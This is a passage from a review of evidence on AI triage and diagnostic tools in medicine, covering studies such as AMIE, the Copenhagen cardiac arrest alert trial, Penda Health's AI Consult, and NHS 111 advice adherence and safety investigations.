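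Writing down its reasons also led the model to ask better questions. In one example, it noted that the patient had listed current medications but had not mentioned any liver disease, so it asked about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine. But when every patient got the same number of questions regardless of the model's confidence, accuracy eventually fell as that number grew.

In these experiments, a better result can come from asking at the right time, asking the right thing or interpreting the answer correctly. *ALFA* (2025) used the MediQ setup to isolate the effect of asking the right thing. It replaced only the part of the system that writes the questions and kept the same model for deciding when to stop and which answer to give, so any difference in accuracy should come from the quality of the questions.

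MediQ and SymptomAI conflict less than they appear to. The basic MediQ test allowed models to ask questions, whereas the model-led SymptomAI styles required them to, and two of those styles specified what the questions should cover. Real people can also answer most questions about their own symptoms, while MediQ's simulated patient could only give information contained in an exam question. Some of the loss in accuracy in MediQ therefore comes from the test itself. MediQ also used models that are now at least two years old. It is still good evidence that adding "ask questions if you need to" to a prompt is not enough.

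Neither experiment gives credit for a question that helps determine where a patient should go for care but doesn't narrow the diagnosis. Developers who choose an interview style by its diagnostic accuracy may therefore drop questions that would have prevented under-triage.

### Who was let into the studies

Google has also tested a chatbot called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. The first study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), compared it with primary care doctors in 149 scenarios in which trained actors played the patients. The researchers warned that the study did not represent usual practice.

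Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the doctor received the transcript and a summary. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, as recorded in the patient's chart eight weeks later, in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions included it in 75%. Clinicians who didn't know the source of each plan rated AMIE's plans as highly as the doctors' for appropriateness and safety, but lower for practicality and cost-effectiveness.

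The doctors had seen AMIE's suggestions before they met the patients, so their own diagnoses, and possibly the final diagnoses in the charts, were not fully independent of the chatbot's.

For triage, the bigger problem is that the study's entry criteria, though reasonable for a first trial, ruled out many of the people who are hardest to triage. Clinic staff had already decided that the participants did not need emergency care. Participants also had to have a single main complaint, speak English as their main language, be registered with the clinic and its online portal, and use a computer instead of a phone. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose complaint concerned mental health.

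They also make the safety record difficult to interpret. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it, for example if the patient was in danger of harm, but never had to. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, and that limit applies only to patients like these. Suppose that 2% of the people who contact a clinic have an emergency and that staff recognise 95% of those emergencies. Out of 1,000 people, 20 have an emergency and staff send 19 of them to hospital, which leaves one among the other 981. A study of 100 people from those 981 would include no emergencies about nine times out of ten, so a chatbot that missed every emergency would usually finish with a perfect record.

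The supervising physician also spoke to each patient right after the chat and corrected any errors. This protected the patients, but it means the study can't show what they would have done with only the chatbot's advice.

A study of a telemedicine service by Saenz and colleagues (2026) narrowed its cases differently, using a confidence threshold set in advance. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the leading diagnosis of an autonomous AI system matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 consultations in which the system's confidence was above the threshold. In the excluded cases, agreement was 87.0%, so disagreement was about three and a half times as common (13.0% against 3.7%). The threshold removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true one.

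Abstention worked roughly as intended here. A service could use the same threshold, as long as a clinician saw the patients below it. But the study also left out consultations that covered several unrelated problems or ended without a reasonably definite diagnosis. A service can't apply the second exclusion to new patients, because it can't know before a clinician makes a diagnosis whether it will be definite. Neither percentage therefore shows how the system would perform on everyone who logs in. Both also measure agreement on diagnosis, not urgency.

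SymptomAI had the least restrictive enrolment of the three studies, since any Fitbit user in the country could join whatever their symptoms. However, the consent form stated that the study did not provide medical care, and someone with crushing chest pain is unlikely to respond to an invitation from a fitness app. Studies with real patients are still rare in this field. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in health care, of which only 5% used data from real patient care, and a later review of 4,609 studies that found only 19 prospective randomised trials using real-world data.

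### One case, several people typing

A symptom checker's answer to the same case can depend on who enters it. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, using 114 vignettes and a symptom checker made by Healthily. Three people without medical training entered every vignette, and the researchers compared the resulting urgency levels, using nine categories from no triage advice to an emergency ambulance. They repeated the exercise twice with stricter instructions, each time with three testers.

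| Instructions to the testers | Kappa for urgency | All three got the same urgency | All three got different urgencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the case as you see fit | 0.51 | 42.1% | 8.8% |
| Use the prescribed main complaint | 0.66 | 59.6% | 7.9% |
| Also decline any symptom not in the vignette | 0.71 | 64.0% | 1.8% |

Much of the disagreement arose at the first step. When testers could choose the main complaint themselves, all three chose the same medical concept in only 18.4% of cases, and no two agreed in 46.5%. The first complaint can determine which questions follow, so telling testers which one to use helped a great deal, but real patients have to choose it themselves.

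When the testers entered the same vignettes again about six months later, they got the same urgency level only 50.0% to 59.6% of the time. Changes to the software between the two rounds could explain some of the differences.

With the strictest instructions, all three testers entered the case exactly as written in only 30.7% of vignettes. Some errors were slips, but others came from the software or the text. The symptom checker required testers to classify any cough as dry or productive, even if the vignette did not specify. Another vignette mentioned multiple sexual partners but not whether the patient used protection, and all the testers reported unprotected sex.

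These differences also changed how accurate the software appeared. It named the correct condition for 43.9% of the cases when one tester entered them and 57.0% when another did, although both followed the strictest instructions. If researchers compared two symptom checkers using one tester for each, a 13-point gap could be due more to the testers than to the products.

Meczner and colleagues work for Healthily, but a company gains little from showing that its own product gives inconsistent answers. A more important limitation is that kappa weights all disagreements equally, whether the advice changes from routine care to care within 48 hours or from self-care to an ambulance. The study therefore does not show how many of the differences would have endangered anyone.

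It is also unclear whether real patients would vary more or less than the testers. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a follow-up of earlier tests, suggests that patients would enter their complaints less reliably and more ambiguously than mock users with a tidy vignette. Meczner and colleagues, however, point out that testers may make more mistakes than patients because they are not reporting their own symptoms. Both could be right, since someone with stomach pain knows where it hurts but may not know that a black stool is worth mentioning.

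A symptom checker that performs well when physicians test it may perform worse when the public uses it. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, physicians entered cases based on past incidents into a symptom checker meant for patients. The researchers acknowledge that physicians are more likely than patients to infer correctly what a vignette leaves out and may understand the software's terms better.

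### Can simulated patients stand in for real ones?

Researchers can't wait for thousands of people with an emergency such as a brain bleed to use each new chatbot, so they also need simulated patients. These can present the same emergency to every model as often as necessary without putting anyone at risk, but it is difficult to make them behave like real patients.

Li and colleagues measured how many of their simulated patient's statements were supported by its record. When a language model answered from the full record, only 55.9% were supported. Telling it to use only the record raised this to 62.8%. The best method, which split the record into single facts and had the model select the relevant ones, raised it to 89.1%. About one statement in nine was still unsupported, so a triage model could respond correctly to what the simulated patient said and still make the wrong decision for the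 case in the record.

A simulated patient that always recites the record correctly is also unrealistic. When the daughter of the woman with pressure under her breastbone told the call handler that it wasn't chest pain, she gave an answer that would score badly for accuracy, but a triage model has to cope with answers like that. Patient simulators should therefore represent the underlying illness accurately but make realistic mistakes when describing it, and researchers should record which mistakes they introduced.

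Sivanathan and colleagues propose three tests for a simulator, in increasing order of difficulty:

1. Clinicians who read real and simulated conversations without labels can't tell them apart.
2. Rare, dangerous conditions appear as often and in as many forms as they do in real patients.
3. A model's performance with simulated patients predicts its performance with real ones.

The first test is the easiest to pass and the least informative, because a fluent conversation can still omit the wrong details. The second requires data on how people with emergencies actually describe them, including people who leave out the decisive symptom. The third matters most to anyone who wants to rely on the results.

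SymptomAI makes a version of the third test possible. Researchers could run its five interview styles with simulated patients and check whether the base style again comes last, and by a similar margin. Simulated patients who volunteer too much would probably shrink the gap, because the base chatbot would receive the important facts without asking. The test would validate the simulator only for diagnosis. To validate it for triage, researchers would first need clinicians to assign an urgency level to the SymptomAI conversations.

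## Studies of clinicians who receive a model's advice

Many triage tools advise a nurse or dispatcher, who makes the decision. Even an accurate tool may change very little, because clinicians can overlook its advice, reject it or receive it too late. They can also accept wrong advice.

### How good advice gets lost

Suppose 100 patients with emergencies come to a department whose nurses, working alone, would recognise 80 and miss 20. A model catches 18 of those 20, and the nurses accept its advice half the time, so they rescue 9 patients:

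emergencies rescued = emergencies nurses would miss × share the model catches × share of that advice nurses accept

The model also makes mistakes about patients whom the nurses would have triaged correctly. If it wrongly rates 8 of those 80 emergencies as non-urgent and the nurses accept half of that advice too, they miss 4 that they would otherwise have recognised. In total, the nurses recognise 85 emergencies with the model's help, compared with 80 without it and 90 for the model alone.

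If the nurses followed the model every time, they would also recognise 90. If they accepted 14 of the 18 correct warnings and only 2 of the 8 false reassurances, they would recognise 92. A department therefore gains most when its nurses can tell good advice from bad, which is harder to teach than always following the model. Auditor models could sort some of the advice for them, though Brown and colleagues tested these only on simulated clinicians.

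*AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, published in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a comparison of a model's admission predictions with those of more than 500 emergency nurses, covering nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy. This suggests that the nurses had little information about who would be admitted that the model lacked, though they may still have had some about who was in danger. The comparison doesn't show what nurses do when a model disagrees with them.

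### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

A hospital that gives every triage nurse a new tool on the same day can only compare the months afterwards with the months before. If nurses recognised 80% of emergencies in winter and 85% in summer, the tool may have helped, but the department may also have been quieter or better staffed, or the nurses may have taken more care because they knew someone was measuring their work. The advice can also change the outcomes used to judge it.

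*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built reminders based on decision trees into its record software in 2019 and 2020. Within 12 months, adherence to clinical guidelines had risen to over 90%, from a national baseline of 40%. Because the baseline was national and Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, these figures don't show how much the reminders improved adherence.

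A short follow-up can also overstate how useful a tool will be once the novelty fades. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot in a large hospital's emergency department in which clinicians' use of the tool declined steadily over four weeks.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by randomly deciding who receives the advice and comparing both groups over the same period.

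### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Copenhagen's emergency medical service between September 2018 and December 2019. The software is now old, but the trial is still one of the clearest tests of whether a better model leads to better decisions.

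The software analysed emergency calls and updated its estimate of the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, a randomising program determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. The researchers later checked a national registry to see which patients had had a cardiac arrest.

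| Confirmed cardiac arrests | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On average, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, and those in the other group recognised it 22 seconds after the hidden alert would have appeared, so showing the alert saved little time. Dispatchers also failed to recognise 22 arrests for which the alert was on their screens.

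The trial was poorly suited to detecting a small benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect a difference of ten percentage points. But it included only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests among them. Even perfect compliance could therefore have added only 9.5 points. The observed gain was 2.6 points, about a quarter of that maximum, with a simple 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. The alerts may have helped a little, but the dispatchers clearly did not follow them consistently.

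The dispatchers had some reason not to rely on the software. Across all the calls it processed, it detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers detected 77.5%, but fewer than one in five of its alerts was correct. Dispatchers who check several alerts in a row and find no cardiac arrest may come to trust their own judgement more. The software was also unavailable for about a quarter of the calls during the trial, so dispatchers could not count on it to catch the arrests they missed.

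Following the alerts might have been worthwhile anyway. The researchers calculate that if dispatchers in both groups had always followed the alerts, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. If a service considers a missed cardiac arrest worse than 28 unnecessary ambulance journeys, its dispatchers should act on an alert even though it is probably false. If the alert doesn't show this trade-off, each dispatcher has to work it out during the call.

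Prospective evaluations of dispatch software remain uncommon, according to the review *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*. In a newer randomised trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested a risk score at two Swedish sites at times when more patients needed an ambulance than there were ambulances available. For patients whom a nurse had given a low priority, they randomly assigned either usual practice or the score to help decide who should get an ambulance first. They judged the score by where the first available ambulance went, which depends on the nurses' decisions as well as the model's accuracy. A wrong score can make a sicker patient wait longer, but it doesn't send out an extra ambulance.

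### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Three studies of Penda Health's clinics show what busy clinicians do with a language model's advice. The task they cover is much broader than triage, and they do not report a rate of under-triage. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to comment on history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment. Most of the clinicians who use it are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship.

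In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to request advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The advice contained a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%), and the reviewers considered 37 of these a major safety concern. In 67 of the 115 (58%), the clinician's final notes fully or partly reflected the harmful advice. Sivanathan and colleagues give this figure as 59%, apparently because they added two rounded percentages. Follow-up reviews found no adverse patient outcomes resulting from the harmful advice.

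Sivanathan and colleagues conclude that the clinicians did not reliably catch the model's failures. The figures support that, but automation bias may not explain all 67 cases. In 37 of the 115 visits, the advice omitted an important possible diagnosis. A clinician who hadn't thought of that diagnosis either would leave it out of the notes even if they ignored the advice. A harmful drug recommendation is different, because the clinician usually has to do something to adopt it.

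Clinicians also often rejected the advice, making no changes in response to it in 62% of visits. The reviewers found that the tool had fully or partly reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits, but in another 548 a risk remained. More notes became safer (118) than ended up containing harmful advice (67), although these counts don't account for how serious each risk was. Agweyu and colleagues point out that clinicians adopted harmful advice more readily than helpful advice. This may be because adding a prescription takes seconds, while taking a better history or doing another examination takes time that clinicians in a busy clinic may not have.

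### Fewer errors on paper

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. The new version checks the notes whenever a clinician moves on from an important field, such as the main complaint or the diagnosis. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can keep the original decision.

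Korom and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians within each of 15 clinics to have this version or not. The 57 clinicians who had it and the 49 who did not handled nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in history-taking.

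The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, both very high rates. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the unusually high baseline and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported improvement. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

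Raters who see only the notes can't tell better care from better record-keeping. If an alert prompts a clinician to write down that a child is drinking normally, the history looks more complete even if the clinician had already asked. Among patients who answered a call from the clinic eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes.

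A later trial measured patients' outcomes more rigorously. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the second version of the tool and analysed data from 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinician did not.

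After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the effect because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 of 675 patients were in the control group, while at another 1,088 of 1,489 were in the tool group. If some clinics had more treatment failures than others, the unadjusted rates would be misleading. The estimated effect is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

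Experts again gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the tool, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. Several things could explain why patient outcomes did not change even though the notes were better. Most primary care patients recover regardless of the quality of the notes, and what happens after they leave the clinic also affects their outcomes. Clinicians in the control group may also have learned good habits from colleagues or from the first version of the tool, which Penda had introduced the year before.

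A more serious limitation for triage is that the trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency stabilisation or referral, so it can't show whether the tool helps clinicians recognise the most urgent cases. There were only 31 deaths or hospital admissions, 14 with the tool and 17 without. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Training and feedback

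Of the ways to help clinicians use advice well, training has the most direct evidence here. Penda's staff tracked how often the last check of a visit still showed a red alert, which meant that the clinician had not resolved the problem by the software's criteria. Korom and colleagues could also measure this in the control group because the software ran there too, with its results hidden.

At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians were mostly not acting on the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% in the main period.

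This comparison is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison because the control group shows what would probably have happened without the tool. But it doesn't isolate the effect of coaching, because Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, and nobody randomly chose which clinicians got a coach. Some clinicians hardly responded, and the 10% who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

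The measure could encourage automation bias, because a clinician's ranking improves whether they clear a red alert by correcting a mistake or by obeying bad advice. In the later trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Coaches could reduce this danger by including examples of wrong advice and crediting clinicians who reject it.

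Low compliance was still the larger problem in that trial, which used no extra incentives. The experts considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice to be unjustified.

Training can also improve recognition without a model. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* cites work by Hardeland and colleagues in which education, simulated calls and feedback raised dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest from 89% to 95%, and delayed recognition fell from 21% to 6%. This is a bigger gain than the Copenhagen alerts produced, but the comparison is rough because the two studies measured different services. A dispatch centre considering alerts should at least compare them with training that costs the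 same.

### Fewer and better-timed alerts

Penda's early tests produced too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history. The requests for detail were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change how they worked drastically to satisfy them all, so Penda made the rule more lenient. Because of a software fault, closing one alert also triggered another check before the clinician had finished typing, which sometimes produced a further alert. So many alerts could understandably lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because they see too many.

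Timing caused as much trouble as quantity. In one early design, the software checked the notes only when the patient moved on to the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the visit, so the patient could have collected the wrong medicine before the software had anything to check. Penda coached them to type during the consultation. A triage nurse who enters measurements half an hour late would create the same problem, which improving the model would not solve.

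These changes were sensible, but Korom and colleagues did not compare clinicians who received many alerts with those who received few. They did provide a way to decide which alerts deserve attention. The table shows how often physicians found an error in visits that ended with each colour.

| Type of advice | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
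| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

The colours for diagnosis and treatment were informative, but those for tests were not, because errors were about as common after a green tick as after a red alert. A service that found this pattern could stop interrupting people about tests, or fix that part of the software first.

The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* similarly contrasts tools built into clinical work with tools that only issue passive alerts. In one included study of 6,848 pneumonia patients, the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with decision support. But the tools also differed in purpose and patients, so the contrast can't show that better integration caused the better results.

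### Recording one's own judgement first

A nurse who writes down a triage level before seeing the model's answer has to form an independent opinion, and the department gets a record of every level the nurse then changes. The department can use this record to count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, so drafting a plan first did not prevent the model from influencing them. Because every health worker drafted first, the study can't show whether they would have accepted more bad advice if they had seen the model's answer at the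 start.

Some doctors already work this way by choice. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically described considering possible diagnoses themselves before using a language model to check them. Interviews can't establish whether this habit prevents errors. The habit would be easier to keep up in a consulting room than at a dispatch desk, where the Copenhagen software raised its alert in less than a minute and a half on average.

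### Showing reasons

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the Copenhagen tool gave no explanation for its alerts. Dispatchers could see that the tool had flagged a possible cardiac arrest, but not which of the caller's words had triggered the alert. AI Consult, by contrast, gives a reason and a suggested action with each warning. Clinicians still left many of its red alerts unresolved until the coaching began, so reasons alone were not enough to make them act.

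Reasons may be more useful for spotting bad advice. In the first Kenyan study, the model read "FGC" in a note as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". It also treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, which Agweyu and colleagues consider a misreading at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A clinician who saw either reason could dismiss the advice at once, whereas a red alert alone would not reveal the mistake. But a fluent explanation could make wrong advice more convincing, particularly when the advice omits a diagnosis and the explanation contains nothing false. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to give clinicians the same correct and incorrect advice with and without reasons, then count how often they accepted each.

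## Triage services in daily use: patient behaviour, incidents and oversight

A triage service runs every day, long after a trial of a few months would have ended, and its users learn how it works. Much of the evidence about services in operation comes from England, where the National Health Service (NHS) sorts millions of requests a year by telephone and online form. Some studies count events, such as hospital visits after a call. Others collect accounts from patients and staff, which can reveal a problem but not how common it is.

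### Fixed rules and learned models

NHS 111, England's non-emergency telephone line, uses a question tree called NHS Pathways. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), predecessor of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes how it works in *NHS 111's response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic* (2022). A call handler without clinical training asks the questions, starting with those about life-threatening symptoms. The system does not diagnose. All NHS 111 services and half of England's ambulance services use NHS Pathways, for more than 20 million callers a year.

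General practices in England must offer an online consultation tool, which lets patients send a request and receive a reply later. HSSIB's *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* (2024) found that some tools accept free text and others ask structured questions. Several included AI that gave advice on triage, but staff varied in how well they understood what it did and how accurate it was.

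If a question tree sends patients with chest pain to the wrong place, its owners can find the faulty branch and change it. A learned model may have no single faulty part, and retraining it can change other answers too. Evidence about patients' behaviour probably applies to both kinds of software, since patients rarely know which kind they are using. But NHS 111's error rates come from fixed rules and trained call handlers, so they do not apply to learned models.

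### Learning what to write

GPs told HSSIB that some patients gave inaccurate answers to online questions to get the outcome they wanted, which the GPs called "gaming". Their accounts don't measure how often this happens. According to Digital Health's *Patient harm linked to GP tech is ‘underreported’, says report* (2024), the investigation also held focus groups with 35 patients, but that is too few to estimate the frequency.

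For *Choreographing Triage*, Brenman, Spitters and colleagues (2026) spent about 600 hours observing three English practices and interviewed patients and staff. Patients described learning to use phrases such as "severe mental illness" or "complex patient", or to attach photographs, when they wanted an urgent appointment or a particular type of consultation. One patient ignored the questions and filled every field with a plea, in capital letters, to see someone. Doctors became wary of alarming language, and one interpreted a graphic description of vomiting blood as a test of whether the doctor would call back.

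Dismissing a symptom because some patients exaggerate it is understandable but dangerous. Suppose 100 requests a year mention vomiting blood, and 20 of those patients have a serious bleed. If another 100 patients without a serious bleed start using the phrase to get an appointment, the share with a serious bleed falls from 20% to 10%. If missing a serious bleed is counted as 10 times as bad as making an unnecessary urgent referral, the threshold for referral is 9.1%, so the practice should still treat all these requests as urgent. A doctor who dismisses the phrase would miss the 20 patients with serious bleeds, and a model retrained on the new records might do the same.

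Some of this behaviour is honest. A patient with a severe mental illness who has learned to mention it supplies a fact that the form might otherwise have missed. Most patients have to guess which answers work, unlike the fully informed Contestant in the theory of strategic classification.

Turner, Morris and colleagues (2021) collected accounts from 19 patients and 18 staff, mostly in 2019, for *Unintended consequences of online consultations*. Some patients did not know who would read their message or how to describe their symptoms. The researchers did not report gaming, but most of the practices had few online users at the time, so patients had had little chance to learn which wording worked.

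When appointments are scarce, patients have a reason to exaggerate. Some practices cap the number of online requests they accept each day, and patients told HSSIB that practices could reach the cap within minutes of opening. Investigators watched a father arrive at 9.30am to book an urgent appointment for his son. He had already tried the online tool, which had closed, and the receptionist told him to ring 111 because no appointments were left. Better triage questions will not remove the incentive to exaggerate if only the most alarming requests get an appointment that day.

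### Advice that people do not follow

*Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.63 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2013 and 2017 to visits to major emergency departments within the next 48 hours.

| Outcome of the call | Went to an emergency department | Admitted, of those who went | Non-urgent, of those who went |
|---|---|---|---|
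| Self-care or primary care | 10.5% | 36.7% | 11.7% |
| Go to an emergency department | 68.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| Ambulance sent | 69.7% | 50.9% | 5.2% |

Patients who went to hospital without being advised to go were admitted more than twice as often as those who followed advice to go. Callers may have judged their own condition better than NHS 111 did, but there are other possible explanations. Some may have seen a GP, as advised, who then sent them to hospital. Others may have got worse after the call. Older patients were also more likely to need admission, and call handlers seldom told them to make their own way to an emergency department.

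Among callers whose outcome was self-care, 18.2% went to an emergency department, and half of those arrived within about an hour of the call. Many of them probably never accepted the advice, but the self-care category also includes people who hung up before receiving a recommendation.

Of the callers NHS 111 directed to self-care or primary care, 3.8% were later admitted to hospital through the emergency department. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the service mis-triages many hundreds of thousands of cases a year, but the data do not firmly support this, because a later visit or admission does not prove that the original advice was wrong.

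About 31% of callers advised to go to an emergency department did not attend one. Some may have gone to a walk-in centre or minor injuries unit, which the study did not count. The similar gap among callers sent an ambulance is even harder to attribute to patients' behaviour, because paramedics sometimes decide that a hospital visit is unnecessary.

In *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022) found from London's NHS 111 records that callers followed the advice in 49% of the 759,138 cases the researchers could classify. Two-thirds of the 3.58 million cases had no recorded advice. The 49% is probably too low, because the linked records included out-of-hours GPs but not daytime GP appointments. A caller who was advised to see a GP and did so the next morning could count as having ignored the advice. The study also looked only at the next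 service each caller used, so someone who was advised to go to hospital but consulted an out-of-hours GP on the way did not count as following the advice.

For a triage model used by people at home, adherence to the advice can matter as much as its accuracy. Suppose 100 people have an emergency and a model directs 80 of them to hospital. If 69% of those follow the advice, 55 arrive. A model that directed 90 to hospital would raise the number to 62, but so would persuading 78% of the original 80 to go. People with real emergencies may follow advice more often than the average caller, so the number who are told to go but don't could be smaller than in this example.

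Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson (2026) report in *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* that people abandon nearly 18% of the 20.6 million calls to NHS 111 each year before they speak to an adviser. An evaluation of only the advice given would leave out these calls, which number about 3.7 million a year.

### What safety investigations found

The 2022 HSIB report examines the deaths of four men who had Covid-19 symptoms in spring 2020. Each man or his family had rung NHS 111 several times. Three of the men had diabetes and one had multiple sclerosis. Investigators chose the cases from families' accounts in focus groups and traced each patient's contacts with the service. The cases therefore help explain how triage can go wrong, but they do not provide a failure rate.

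NHS England had set up a separate response service for callers with Covid-19 symptoms. Its script did not assess other illnesses, and it passed callers to a clinician only if they were too ill to do any of their usual activities. The ordinary NHS 111 line had a safer rule that callers with conditions such as diabetes should speak to a clinician, but some of them did not. A better script would have addressed the problem with the Covid-19 service, but the problem with the 111 line was that it did not always follow its own rule.

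Some people with Covid-19 had low blood oxygen without feeling breathless, so asking about breathlessness could not identify them, even if they answered honestly. Services later recognised that measuring oxygen levels was important.

Callers also had trouble getting through to NHS 111, which answered only about half of its calls in March 2020. The investigators received no recordings from the Covid-19 response service, although its contract required them, so they could not check what call handlers had asked or how callers had replied.

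The 2024 report on online tools describes a patient who asked about a skin problem and mentioned a history of skin cancer. A GP telephoned and made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate for the type of cancer suspected. When the problem got worse, the patient sent a second request that described more worrying symptoms but did not mention the earlier cancer. Administrative staff marked it as routine because they assumed a specialist was already following the patient. Two weeks later, a GP suspected a more aggressive cancer, and the patient needed complex surgery. The practice's way of working had not linked the second request to the history in the first.

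HSSIB found few formal reports of harm involving online tools. Staff described examples of actual or potential harm that they had not always reported, and some GPs insisted on seeing or speaking to every patient because they did not trust the forms. The low count may therefore reflect both poor reporting and extra caution by GPs. According to HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*, NHS England responded to a recommendation that it evaluate the risks by saying it was already working to improve digital clinical safety.

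*Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* examines 95 British incidents drawn from complaints, settled claims and reports. The causes included gathering too little information and using the wrong algorithm. The researchers also followed 12 practices from 2021 to 2023 to learn why incidents were rare there. Their analysis is qualitative, so it identifies causes but doesn't measure how often each leads to harm.

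General-purpose chatbots have no comparable incident record. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, included the misuse of AI chatbots in its 2026 ranking of health technology hazards, but the ranking is a judgement about danger rather than a count of injured patients.

### When extra referrals delay other patients

A cautious model can be harmful in a full department. In the simplest queueing model, where patients arrive at random and join a single queue, the average wait in hours is:

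wait = arrivals per hour ÷ [capacity per hour × (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour)]

If a department can treat 10 patients an hour and 9 arrive, the average wait is 54 minutes. If a new triage app raises arrivals to 9.5 an hour, the average wait rises to 114 minutes. Real departments treat the sickest patients first, so most of the extra delay falls on lower-priority patients, including any emergencies that staff have under-triaged.

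The ratio of the harm from a missed emergency to the harm from an unnecessary referral should therefore change with crowding. If crowding triples the harm from each unnecessary referral, a ratio of 300 falls to 100. For the headache patient who has not mentioned sudden onset, that changes the right answer from referral to staying at home, although her own risk is the same. A model with a fixed threshold would give the same answer regardless of crowding.

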